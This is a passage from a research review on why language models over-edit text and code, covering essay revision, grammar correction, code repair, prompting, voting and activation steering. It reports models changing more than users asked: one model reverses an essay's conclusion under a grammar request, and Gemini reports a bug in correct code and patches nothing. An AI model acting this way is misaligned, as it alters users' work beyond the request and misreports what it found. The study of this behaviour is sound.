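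*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of human and model revisions. It uses a 2021 collection of essays, from before ChatGPT existed, in which 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars, then revised their drafts after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to three tuned models: gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model. They asked the models for five things: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and expansion of its ideas. In the main comparison, the models also received the expert's feedback, so their revisions can be compared with those the students made from the same drafts and advice.

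To compare meanings, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that no human essay in the collection occupied. The researchers report worrying shifts even when they asked the models for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

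The empty region is weaker evidence than it seems. None of these students' essays fell there, but a professional columnist's article on self-driving cars might well. An editor that always chose the most likely wording could also produce text outside the range of human essays, as in the example of the ten choices.

The changes in vocabulary say more about direction. The researchers measured them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and those by gpt-5-mini nearly three times the human level. The models also changed which kinds of words the essays used:

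| Change in frequency from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40 to 60% | Down 31 to 56% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57 to 90% | Up 40 to 87% |

General revisions also removed a quarter to a half of the determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). They contained 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, while the students barely changed the emotional tone. One student had joked that self-driving cars sound like something from *Back to the Future*. When gemini-2.5-flash expanded the essay, it replaced the joke with a general remark about futuristic fiction.

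These figures may not count against the fluency prior, even though the models removed pronouns and determiners, which are among the most common words in English. How common a word is depends on the kind of text. The assignment asked for something a local newspaper could print as an opinion piece, and a model might assign a higher probability to impersonal prose there than to a student's anecdotes. Abdulhai and colleagues could not check this because they tested no base model. They suggest that training for positive human responses may reward text that most people find convincing, which would explain why the essays became both more emotional and more analytical.

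#### The minimal and grammar requests

The evidence that the models ignored requests for restraint is weaker than the main results suggest. The prompt for minimal edits read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a rewrite. With the expert's feedback, each model's vocabulary divergence under this prompt averaged at least 0.57, and Claude Haiku's was higher than under the prompt for general revision. The second column of model figures in the table therefore shows how models rewrite an essay at a similar length, and is little evidence of whether they can edit lightly.

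The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a fairer test, but in the main comparison it came with the expert's feedback, which covered matters such as claims and evidence. Without the feedback, the essays moved very little. The average shift in meaning was 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding, depending on the model. With the feedback, it was 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. A second embedding shows how far apart the two requests were when the models saw no feedback:

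| Average shift in meaning, no feedback | "Minimal" request | Grammar request |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |

The advice that accompanied the grammar request therefore probably caused much of the movement under it. A small shift in meaning doesn't rule out over-editing, since a model can reword many sentences without changing what the essay argues. A light revision can also change the argument. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude Haiku revised the essay for grammar, it changed the conclusion to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

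The researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to gpt-4o-mini. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without access did, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as people without access. The experiment tested writing with a chatbot rather than correcting a finished text, but it is relevant to the preference-training account. If people are equally satisfied with text that has lost their voice, training a model on ratings of overall satisfaction would do little to preserve that voice.

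### Rarer words in more predictable text

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured whether rewriting moved stories toward text to which a base model assigns high probability. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 first-person stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken histories. The basic prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, which partly requested changes of style, so the useful evidence is the direction of those changes.

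All three models moved 13 markers of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and function words, such as "of" and "the", by 8%. Words became 8.5% longer, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%, and dashes became more than four times as frequent. Contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech and hardly changed in more formal written recollections, which suggests that the models moved all the stories toward the same level of formality. Rewriting also removed most of the stylistic differences between stories. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

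He then measured the stories' perplexity under GPT-2, an early base model. Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. Edits by all three models lowered it, as the fluency prior would predict. The table gives both kinds of change in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Model | Average change in the 13 style markers | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
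| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.19 |

A word can be rare in general but likely in its context, so edited text can have longer words and a more varied vocabulary and still be more predictable. "Crucial" is much less common than "big", but between "played a" and "role" it is the more likely word. The fluency prior favours whatever is likely in context, so neither a shift toward rarer words nor the loss of pronouns from the student essays is by itself evidence against it.

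The ranking of the models fits the pretraining account less well. If a pull toward likely text had caused the style changes, Gemini, which changed style the most, should also have lowered perplexity the most, but it lowered it the least. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-2 may give poor perplexity estimates for some styles. Correcting spelling and punctuation also lowers perplexity, so any competent editor would have lowered it somewhat. A better test would exclude those corrections and compare the probability of each remaining replacement with that of the words it replaced.

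### Style at different stages of training

None of these editing studies includes a base model, so evidence about the origin of the assistant style has to come from free writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their tuned versions by giving both the same human-written openings in five genres, from news to fiction. It keeps only continuations close in length to the human original.

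The first measure was overlap with a large collection of public text from before 2023. It is the average, over every word in a continuation, of the length of the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection. Text full of ordinary phrases scores high. In all five genres, the human continuations scored highest, the base models came second and the tuned models last. Later training therefore moved the models' writing away from the kind of text they learned from in pretraining, as we would expect if later training causes the change in style.

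Anand and colleagues' second measure was how often AI-text detectors flagged each continuation. Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors they tried, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. This shows that tuned models have a recognizable style that their base versions mostly lack. It is weaker evidence that base models write like people, because a detector may recognize only chatbot style. They also discarded incoherent base-model text before running the detectors, and in both of their comparisons they treated supervised fine-tuning and preference training as one step.

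Li and colleagues separated the stages. Their figures for *The New Yorker* show the final OLMo model, after preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable results, missing the human level on the opposite side from the base model:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
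| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

They write that the final model ended further from human writing than the base model on each of these measures. Their own figures don't support that. The final model was closer than the base model to the human level for conflict and surprise, and the two were about equally far from it for neutral sentences. This doesn't affect their separate finding, based on style embeddings, of increasing distance from human style.

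Variation in style from story to story fell from six times the human level in the base model to 0.84 times after supervised fine-tuning and 0.49 times after preference training. The first drop is hard to interpret because the base model received only the opening of a story, while the tuned versions received it with an instruction in chat format. The second drop is better evidence that preference training made the style more uniform, because both tuned versions received prompts in the same format.

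The final model also adapted less to its source. In human writing, the combined share of conflict and surprise differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between *The New Yorker* and two collections of amateur and workshop fiction, but in the final model's continuations it differed by only 3.3 points. A model that edited with such a strong default style would change distinctive writing most.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked whether training makes different models resemble one another. They compared answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages. The average distance between the embeddings of their answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable results. Most of this convergence in content came with preference training, which could reflect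 a common taste among raters. However, Ai2 developed both models, and similar training data could have had the same effect.

By contrast, differences in form, in the use of headings and in how answers open and close, became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning and had grown further by the last stage. So preference training did not simply give both models one assistant style. Qiu and colleagues prompted the base models with worked examples and therefore treat those models only as a reference, so the change from base model to supervised fine-tuning is unmeasured.

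### Why narrower output does not mean heavier editing

Several studies find that supervised fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's output more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of OLMo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

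branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

A model has a branching factor of 4 if it splits its probability equally between four tokens at every step, and 1 if it always puts all its probability on a single token.

| Model | Measure | Drop at supervised fine-tuning | Drop at preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Diversity of meaning | 62% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Diversity of meaning | 38% | 23% |
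| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The percentages for OLMo 3 are shares of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect than preference training in every row except the one for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In another set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to 2.17. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data matters more than the method, because the Think model learned from the answers of two models, while the data for Instruct came from more sources.

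These drops in branching factor do not show that over-editing increased. Unlike a story, which can continue well in many ways, a request to correct one spelling mistake has essentially one right answer. A perfectly restrained editor would always give that answer and have a branching factor close to 1. Narrowing could make a model copy more reliably or rewrite more reliably, depending on which it already favoured. It might explain why many unnecessary edits recur each time a model corrects the same sentence, but not why the model makes them.

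The style itself carries over better. In the experiment on money and happiness, essays written mostly by the chatbot had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. The same shifts appeared when models revised the student essays. Similarly, the Think version of OLMo 3 wrote stories with a more varied vocabulary than the base model's, but the stories were more alike in meaning. Rewriting likewise made the personal stories richer in vocabulary but harder to tell apart. So when a tuned model rewords a text, it probably moves it toward the style in which it writes freely, but we can't tell from free writing how often it will reword a text.

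Even if edits clearly move text toward assistant style, pretraining could still be part of the cause, because it may have supplied the style that later training made the default. Yang and colleagues had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write answers, and let a small tuned model supply a single word wherever the base model was unsure. The branching factor fell after these words, most of which came near the beginning of an answer. They conclude that the base model already contains these predictable continuations and that later training mainly steers it toward them. This agrees with the mathematics of preference training, in which raters can reward only what the starting model already does at least occasionally.

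### Habits that tuning removes

Tuning doesn't add the same habits to every model. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes and markdown (the symbols chatbots use to format headings, lists and bold text) in model-written essays on everyday topics. In ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, he found 28 markdown features and 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words. The tuned version used no dashes, but GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, about three times the average in a small sample of published essays by people.

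Later training removed Llama's habit of using dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg attributes the difference between companies' models to training on human feedback, but comparing a base model with its final version can't show which later stage was responsible. The sample is also small, and human authors used anywhere from 0.33 to 17 dashes per 1,000 words.

A larger study in Mandarin found a similar exception. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a construction that Chinese readers associate with language models, roughly "not X but Y". Human texts contained it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial chatbots between 2.38 and 8.68 times. In 12 open models, including base versions and versions after supervised fine-tuning or preference training, the rate was between 0 and 1.41, and below 0.5 in ten of them. The usual stages of training after pretraining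 evidently do not create this pattern by themselves. A likelier cause is something specific to the commercial models, such as their training data or their raters' preferences.

These exceptions make "assistant style" a poor standard for judging edits unless it means a particular model's style. If later training gives each model its own habits, each should edit text toward its own way of writing.

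### A model's own code and other models' code

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this prediction in *CROCODIL*. They collected real changes to functions in the programming language Rust and had five models write their own versions of each original function from a description. They kept only versions that passed the project's tests and were not too similar to the developer's code. Each model then made the same change to the versions written by all five.

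For each task, the researchers counted the characters each model changed, ignoring comments and formatting, then rescaled the five counts so that the smallest edit scored 0 and the largest scored 1. This keeps a function that needs a long change from dominating the average.

| Editor | Average on its own code | Averages on the other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
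| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The first four models, which are open-weight, made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues say the models edited their own code up to 14% less. That figure matches the largest gap on their scale, between 0.24 and 0.38, so it means a difference of 0.14 points, not 14% fewer characters changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern, and the researchers do not know why.

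In one of their examples, Olmo 3 7B was editing a function that Qwen had written and also renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td". The task didn't require this, and the new name isn't obviously more common.

The results suggest that models edit code toward their own habits, but do not show where those habits come from. A model gives high probability to code it has just written, so the fluency prior also predicts that the model will leave that code alone. Later training changes those probabilities too, and the study includes no base models that would help separate its effect from that of pretraining. A model might also find its own code easier to follow and therefore need fewer changes, although the models did not always pass the most tests on their own code. The comparison included edits that failed the tests, so some large edits may have been failed attempts at the task.

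Researchers could test whether models edit toward their own style or toward common human code by having the same models, along with base models, edit the developers' original functions. A model that edits toward common human code should change ordinary human functions very little, while one that edits toward its own style should change them about as much as it changes another model's code.

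## What changing the prompt shows

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. So if adding one sentence to the prompt makes a model edit less, the model could already edit lightly, and its training had made it edit more by default. Whether this also rules out pretraining as the cause, on the grounds that a sentence can't undo pretraining, depends on how large the effect is, which edits the model still makes, and what else in the prompt changes the amount of editing.

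### One added clause

Zhu and colleagues gave models the same broken Python functions with two versions of the request. The plain version ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They compared the two versions across 50 combinations of model and reasoning amount.

With the clause, excess edit distance (the size of a change beyond the known repair) fell in all 50 settings, and its average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions repaired rose 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), from 81.5% to 83.7%. The clause contains no hint about the bug, so the most likely reason for the improvement is that needless rewriting sometimes breaks working code.

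The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, "High" means the highest available reasoning effort, and the other models ran without reasoning.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 | 47% |
| GLM 5 | 0.097 | 0.041 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 13% |
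| Qwen3 235B 2507 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 2% |

The added clause barely reduced over-editing in Claude Opus 4.7, which over-edited little to begin with. It also barely reduced over-editing in Qwen3, which over-edited about as much as GPT-5.5 under the plain request. The amount of over-editing therefore doesn't predict how easily an instruction will reduce it. Over-editing seems to be a default that GPT-5.5 can drop when asked. Qwen3 either ignored the clause or had a habit too strong for the clause to change.

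The wording also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried several instructions on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Excess | Functions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Stay within a budget of three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

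The three-line budget removed four fifths of the excess, so the excess that remains under the milder clause can be reduced further, at least for this model. A three-line limit leaves much less open to interpretation than "as much as possible."

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models over-edit mostly because they misread the task, behaving as if the user wanted robust code rather than a local repair. The kinds of bug that led to the largest edits give this some support. Models repaired 87.4% of the functions in which a list slice began or ended one place off, the highest rate among the bug types with heavy over-editing. These repairs also had the largest excess, at 0.353, which difficulty can't explain. The researchers suggest that models take such a bug as a sign of wider problems and treat the surrounding code as unreliable. Both versions of the request also kept the word "complete", which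 worked against the clause by inviting the model to do more.

### Reasoning and model size

If over-editing came from carelessness, more reasoning before the answer should reduce it. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning on the functions it repaired both ways. Under the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced over-editing for most models but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 added considerably more branches and nesting when it reasoned. With the preservation clause, reasoning kept Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to the original code but led DeepSeek V3.2 to change more of it.

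Two older models show a more interesting pattern in the full results:

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.397 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.327 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 |

Reasoning made these models' edits larger under the plain request and smaller under the preservation request. It may have strengthened whichever reading of the task the prompt suggested, leading to a search for more improvements under the plain request and a check for what could be left alone under the preservation request. But these averages cover slightly different sets of successful repairs, and reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's excess editing under either request.

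In the Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct series, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more functions, but their repairs did not become steadily smaller. Under the plain request, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models fixed so few functions that their averages mean little. In the Pythia experiments, larger base models generally copied better, so an inability to copy probably doesn't explain the larger edits at 32 billion. The comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because every model in the series had gone through both.

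### Asking for minimal corrections in prose

Early studies of prompts for grammar correction found that wording mattered a great deal, but they didn't always test for restraint. In 2023, Coyne and colleagues compared ten prompts on the fluency collection JFLEG, scoring the output by its overlap with human corrections (GLEU). GPT-4 scored 24.5 out of 100 when the prompt was "Make this sound more fluent" and 60.1 when the prompt asked it to correct all grammatical and spelling errors and copy any sentence that was already correct. At one sampling setting, putting quotation marks around the learner's sentence lowered GPT-3.5's score from 55.4 to 50.0.

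The researchers chose their final prompt for its score on a fluency dataset, so it may have favoured heavier editing than a learner would want. In the same year, Loem, Kaneko and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for minimal edits. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) called the resulting improvements promising in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, and tested the idea on ten models.

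In one prompt, Davis and colleagues told the model to "Change as few words as possible" and not to rephrase anything already grammatical. In another, they gave it the role of an English teacher who makes only necessary changes. The table shows each model's precision and recall on essays by intermediate learners, using the best prompt for that model.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.3% | 47.7% |
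| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 30.4% | 42.8% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 61.5% | 21.3% |

More than half of GPT-4's edits still matched none of the annotators' corrections, although some of those edits were surely valid alternatives. Adding one to four worked examples did not reliably help, and for most models the best prompt on these essays had no examples. Davis and colleagues concluded that the models might still be biased towards rewriting for fluency.

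Newer models respond more strongly. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, first gave seven models a plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. They then told the models to make the smallest possible edit for each error, without paraphrasing or improving fluency, and finally added eight examples of learners' sentences with the annotators' corrections. These are the results for three of the models, with precision first and recall second:

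| Model | Plain request | Minimal-edit instruction | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6%, 51.1% | 70.2%, 30.7% | 66.1%, 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6%, 53.8% | 65.6%, 31.9% | 63.1%, 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3%, 46.9% | 56.4%, 27.6% | 58.1%, 30.1% |

These figures imply that for every 100 corrections the annotators made, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 38 unmatched edits under the plain request and 13 under the minimal-edit instruction. Its matched edits fell from 51 to 31. The instruction therefore removed about two thirds of the unmatched edits, but also about two fifths of the matched ones.

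A general shift towards copying would produce this result. Suppose an instruction divides the odds of every edit by ten. An edit that the model would have made 95% of the time now happens 66% of the time, while one that it would have made half the time happens only 9% of the time. The least likely edits fall by the largest proportion simply because the model is less willing to edit, even if the instruction doesn't help it tell errors from acceptable wording. The examples then restored some of the lost corrections, probably because they showed which errors the annotators cared about.

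Karpo and Chernodub went further, using Claude Opus 4.6 to examine a model's mistakes and help refine their prompts one rule at a time. The prompt they developed on Gemini 3 Flash lists in plain language what to fix and what to leave alone, and allows only a few kinds of punctuation changes. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro this prompt with 15 sentences at a time, its precision on the BEA-2019 test set was 82.3%, compared with 53.3% for the plain request on single sentences. The F0.5 scores imply that recall fell only from about 74% to about 66%. The resulting F0.5 of 78.3 nearly equals the 78.7 that Staruch and colleagues reached by fine-tuning a model for minimal corrections.

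A model unable to edit lightly could not have done this. But besides asking for restraint, the refined prompt also described the annotators' conventions, so part of the gain comes from choosing the corrections they would choose. A prompt can also suppress too many corrections. The one refined on Gemini 3 Flash cut Qwen3-8B's recall to 6.8% on the development essays, so that model almost stopped correcting.

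### Several sentences in one prompt

Karpo and Chernodub put several sentences into each prompt to save time and money, and found that many models then edited less. The table gives precision and recall on the development essays, with the same instructions and examples at every batch size.

| Model | 1 sentence | 15 sentences | 120 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.6%, 48.4% | 63.0%, 42.8% | 65.7%, 38.4% |
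| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0%, 52.5% | 63.0%, 45.2% | 64.9%, 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.5%, 41.3% | 69.8%, 39.6% | 69.0%, 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7%, 36.5% | 65.0%, 39.5% | 64.4%, 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7%, 53.1% | 55.8%, 53.1% | 53.4%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1%, 32.8% | 63.8%, 24.8% | 65.9%, 11.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 51% when given 120 at once. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%, mostly because it stopped correcting errors. Karpo and Chernodub say the effect holds across the models they tested, but their figures show two exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed slightly more words per sentence in the largest batches than with single sentences, and the amount of editing by Gemini 3 Flash hardly varied with batch size.

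They conjecture that a long prompt leaves the model less attention for stylistic changes, but they did not test this. Alternatively, a model that has lightly corrected the first few sentences of a batch may continue its own pattern, as a base model continues worked examples. In either case, the extra sentences contain no instruction to edit lightly and no information about whether a given phrase is wrong, so the amount of editing can change a good deal even when the user's request stays the same.

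### Keeping the edits that samples share

Edit-level majority voting reduces over-editing after the model has answered. Goto and colleagues sampled eight corrections of each sentence from one model. A program listed the edits in each version, kept those that appeared in enough of the eight to reach a threshold, and applied only those to the original sentence. Unlike choosing the best of the eight versions, this can produce a sentence that matches none of them, which helps when every version includes a needless change.

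The prompt already included the strict wording from Davis and colleagues and four examples, so the experiment concerns the over-editing that remains after an instruction to change as little as possible. On the BEA-2019 test set, voting compares as follows with greedy decoding:

| Model | Greedy precision, recall | Voting precision, recall | Samples that had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 58.4%, 64.4% | 65.0%, 60.3% | 8 of 8 |
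| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.3%, 61.6% | 66.9%, 51.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8%, 62.9% | 73.8%, 53.7% | 7 of 8 |

Goto and colleagues chose each threshold on separate development data. For JFLEG, whose references include more rewording, the best thresholds were only one to three samples. The researchers also found that edits that appeared in more samples were more often correct.

In one of their examples, a learner's sentence contained "when the semester start", "can not" and "travelling". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected "start", but also contracted "can not" and changed "travelling" to the American spelling. Both needless changes remained when an edit had to appear in at least four samples to be kept, but disappeared when it had to appear in seven. The model evidently tended to make these changes, but not every time.

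Voting removes some edits that a model strongly prefers, as well as accidental ones. An edit that it makes 90% of the time appears in all eight samples only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so a unanimous vote discards it more often than not.

Voting also counts only identical edits. Suppose a model replaces "a big role" in all eight samples, writing "a crucial role" in three, "a vital role" in three and "a key role" in two. No edit reaches a threshold of four, so voting restores the original phrase even though every sample changed it. Disagreement between samples shows that the model doesn't consistently prefer one replacement, but it may still consistently change the phrase. The two explanations of over-editing would predict different results here if the fluency prior favoured one dominant alternative while preference training rewarded any visible polish. To test this, researchers would have to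 count how often each original word survives, rather than how often each edit recurs.

### Does responsiveness rule out pretraining?

A prompt removes much of the over-editing, but this doesn't rule out pretraining as the cause. Pretraining and preference training are both over before the user writes anything, so reasoning that ruled out one on those grounds would also rule out the other.

The argument fails because a pretrained tendency can depend on context. Pretraining teaches a model which words are likely to follow a given text, and the prompt is part of that text. In the copying tests by Wei and colleagues, one worked example in the prompt nearly eliminated the tendency to correct in the largest PaLM model, which had only been pretrained.

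The Bayesian account of editing also allows for this. Suppose a common phrase is 100 times as probable as the writer's unusual one, and the evidence that the writer meant the original favours copying by 50 to one. The odds of an edit are then two to one, or a 67% chance. If an instruction to preserve the text makes that evidence 20 times as strong, the odds fall to one to ten, or a 9% chance. The fluency prior is the only cause of edits in this example and stays the same size, but the instruction prevents most of them.

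A large effect is evidence against the idea that models over-edit because they can't copy text or because they favour common wording in every context. In models like GPT-5.5, much of the over-editing seems to come from how they interpret requests to fix or correct text by default. They could have learned this interpretation in pretraining, since published revisions often change more than the errors, but they could also have learned it in supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Later training also contributes to their ability to follow the preservation clause, which makes it even harder to tell where the default came from.

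The number of edits a model still makes when told to edit less doesn't distinguish the two causes either, since both could leave some edits. The type of edit would be more informative, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Karpo and Chernodub compare the probability of the remaining replacements with that of the original words.

Differences between models are weaker evidence. Even with the preservation clause and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had an excess of 0.159, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies pretrain their models to predict text, so that objective alone can't explain the gap, though differences in pretraining data might. *InstructSum* (2026), a summarization benchmark, reports that models from six families also went beyond their instructions when summarizing and added polite but irrelevant material. Training to seem helpful explains this more readily than a pull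 towards common wording does.

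## What models do when nothing needs changing, and what they add

A request to fix or improve something implies that something is wrong with it, so a model that edits heavily may only be responding to that implication. Text and code that are already correct make a better test, because a model that responds only to errors should return them unchanged, while a model with a general tendency to act will edit them anyway. The model's additions can also help identify the cause, because a tendency toward likely text, learned in pretraining, should lead to different additions than a reward for visible improvement in preference training.

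### Looking for bugs in correct programs

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gave two tuned models C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some of which passed all the tests and some of which did not. In each round, the model reviewed a program, and the resulting version became the input for the next round, with no record of earlier changes. In one format, the model named the most important bug and wrote a patch for only the affected lines. The prompt warned that there might be no bugs and told the model to answer "None" in that case. In the other format, the model wrote out the entire corrected program.

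The damage rate is the chance that one round turns a correct program into an incorrect one, and the repair rate is the chance of the reverse. The table gives both for runs that started from correct programs, with the model always choosing its most probable token.

| Model and format | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patches | 0.424 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole program | 0.099 | 0.016 |
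| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, patches | 0.293 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program | 0.165 | 0.040 |

Because these runs began with correct programs, the repair rates measure how often a model undid damage from its own earlier rounds. If Qwen's rates with patches stayed constant, 0.041/(0.041 + 0.424), or about 9%, of the programs would be correct in the long run. In runs that started from incorrect programs, its repair rate was 0.004.

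The damage rate leaves out needless edits that broke nothing, so the models must have changed correct programs more often than this rate shows. But the prompt did not include the contest problem, and a reviewer who doesn't know what a program should output can't be sure it is right. Some of the damage may therefore come from missing information.

Some runs are harder to excuse this way. In one, Gemini removed "+ 1" from a length calculation and restored it in the next round, and both times its explanation contradicted the edit. In another, it reported a bug but supplied a patch identical to the original lines. The model seems to have committed to reporting a bug before finding one.

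Rewriting the whole program did much less damage than patching, which is surprising if over-editing comes from regenerating text token by token. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can often produce one correct version of a program. When it can rewrite everything, it produces that version, but a patch has to fit into someone else's code. If so, whole-program editing could preserve correctness while replacing most of the original, but they did not measure how much it replaced.

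### A direction that raises or lowers editing

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug, then picked out the programs for which it gave more than 90% probability to "yes" and those for which it gave more than 90% to "no". Subtracting the average activations gives a direction:

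v = average activation for "yes" programs − average activation for "no" programs

They ran the patching experiment again, adding γ × v to the activations at one layer, where γ is a number they chose. With γ at −0.5, the model stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program got fixed. With γ at +0.5, it edited for slightly more rounds, but it often tried to replace lines that weren't in the program, which ended the run.

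When a toy program printed "Hello, Word!", the unaltered model corrected the typo, but with a negative γ its output described the string as correct. When the program printed "Hello, World!" instead, the unaltered model found no bugs, but with a positive γ it reported a "deprecated namespace".

The direction does more than make the model say "yes". It was no more similar than a random direction to the one that separates the two answers in the model's output, and it also changed how many issues the model counted under a different prompt. But it doesn't seem to help the model tell real bugs from imaginary ones, since the negative setting suppressed good repairs as completely as needless ones. It seems instead to set how much evidence the model needs before it treats code as faulty.

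Finding this direction does not show which stage of training created it, because a tuned model's activations reflect all of its training. Pretraining on code and bug reports could teach a model to represent faulty code. Supervised fine-tuning could then make the model apply that representation too readily if nearly every program in the debugging examples contained a bug. Preference training could do the same if raters preferred answers that reported a bug.

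To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to look for the direction in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as well, and compare where the same correct programs fall along it before and after each training stage. Finding the direction in the base model would not be enough, because later training could leave it intact and move ordinary programs closer to its "buggy" end.

### Repeated requests to refactor

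Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and it has no clear stopping point. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether coding agents stop when further changes aren't needed. They gave five models 50 short Java programs for standard algorithms and 10 larger student projects that had received high grades. A language model playing a developer asked for further refactoring at each of ten turns, without saying what to change or why. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

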